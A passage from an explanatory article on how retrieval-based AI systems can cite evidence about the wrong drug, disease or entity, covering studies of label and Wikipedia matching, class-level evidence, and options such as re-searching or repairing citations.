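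Their results for diseases show roughly how often this matters. For 17.2% of a sample of 600 recorded drug uses, the drug's Wikipedia article contained the exact name of the disease. Including alternative names, such as "juvenile diabetes" for type 1 diabetes, raised this to 19.3%. A check limited to exact names would have missed about one in nine of these matches.

Searching by product or ingredient name can also produce false matches. A search for tretinoin returned the label of a gel that combines it with clindamycin. The label's warning about inflammatory bowel disease is there because of the clindamycin. Rayeed and colleagues say a clinical system should check which ingredient a warning belongs to before citing it.

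### When the names match but the relation does not

Even a correct entity match doesn't prove that the passage states the claimed fact. Diclofenac treats rheumatoid arthritis, but one sentence on its label mentions the disease only to report that people with osteoarthritis develop symptomatic liver disease more often than people with rheumatoid arthritis. All four human annotators agreed that the sentence states no relation between the drug and the disease. A system that cited it as evidence that diclofenac treats rheumatoid arthritis would be making a true claim about the right drug and disease, but citing a sentence that doesn't support it.

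Other examples from the study fail in different ways:

| Drug and condition | What the text says | Why the match misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine and hypertension | Alpha blockers treat hypertension | The sentence is about other drugs |
| Histrelin and hypertension | It names idiopathic intracranial hypertension | That is a different disease |

To see how common such cases are, the researchers had a small language model judge whether each matching sentence stated the relation recorded in a medical database. For drug uses, 93.4% of the matching sentences in Wikipedia stated the relation, but only 69.6% of those in research abstracts did. The model agreed with the annotators' majority label on 95.5% of a sample.

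A simple keyword search for words such as "treat" or "avoid" agreed on only 64.3%. It missed many warnings in lists of side effects, where the section heading gives the relation and the list items contain only condition names. A checker that sees one sentence at a time would have the same problem, so it needs both the heading and the document's title.

### Evidence about a whole class

Evidence can apply to a claim even when the two have different subjects. The label of the painkiller ketorolac includes a warning that nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) increase the risk of heart attack and stroke. Ketorolac is an NSAID, and all four annotators accepted the sentence as a warning about it. A check that required the same name in the claim and the evidence would reject this useful warning.

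The answer should say that the evidence is about the class, as in "Ketorolac is an NSAID, and NSAIDs increase the risk of heart attack." The reader can then see both the evidence and why it applies. A statement about every NSAID covers ketorolac, but an average for the class may not hold for it, because individual NSAIDs can differ.

The reverse step, from a drug to its class, needs much more support. A trial of drug Y is not evidence about a class just because Y belongs to it. Using Y's 24% to support a claim about X requires some reason to think that the members of the class share the effect, and even then X's figure could differ.

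Models often answer incorrectly when the evidence is about a broader group than the question is. Rayeed and colleagues gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in which most of the wrong options were diseases closely related to the correct one. A passage that named the exact disease raised accuracy on questions about a drug's uses by 11.1 points. A passage that named only a broader family lowered it by 8.2 points, and the models often chose a related disease. They declined to answer 26.0% of these questions, compared with 55.6% when the passage named neither the disease nor its family. Evidence that nearly matches the question seems to make models less likely to decline to answer.

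### What to do after a mismatch

If the evidence is about the wrong entity, the system can refuse to answer, search again or say which entity the evidence is about. Refusing is the simplest option, but it can lose correct answers, and how many depends on how strict the check is. The multi-role procedure that Pavlíček and colleagues tested with their smallest model gave no verdict on 132 of the 300 claims. A single judge using the same model was right on 63 of those 132.

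Searching again is worthwhile if another source is likely to cover the right entity. For questions about dangerous conditions, Rayeed and colleagues replaced passages from Wikipedia and research abstracts with passages from official drug labels. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8% when the label named the condition, but fell by 4.9 points when it didn't. They recommend checking that the new passage names the condition before answering and, if it doesn't, telling the user which source the system searched.

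A system can also repair the citation. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks claims against the cited pages of scanned documents. If the cited page doesn't support a claim but a nearby page does, it changes the citation. If no nearby page does, it removes the claim. If the page's image and its extracted text conflict, it keeps the claim but flags it. On a test set where 34.3% of the citations were correct, the system raised that share to between 87% and 90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims.

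A new citation would fix the claim about drug X only if the documents included a trial of X with the same result. Removing the claim would prevent the error but would also leave out the trial of Y, which a doctor might want to know about. The system can instead change the subject of the claim to Y and add that it found no trial of X.

Whether the system should mention the other entity depends on why the search confused the two. A trial of a similar drug may help a doctor who understands how the drugs differ. When two people share only a name, as in the Battle case, the system should leave out one man's conviction because it provides no information about the other.
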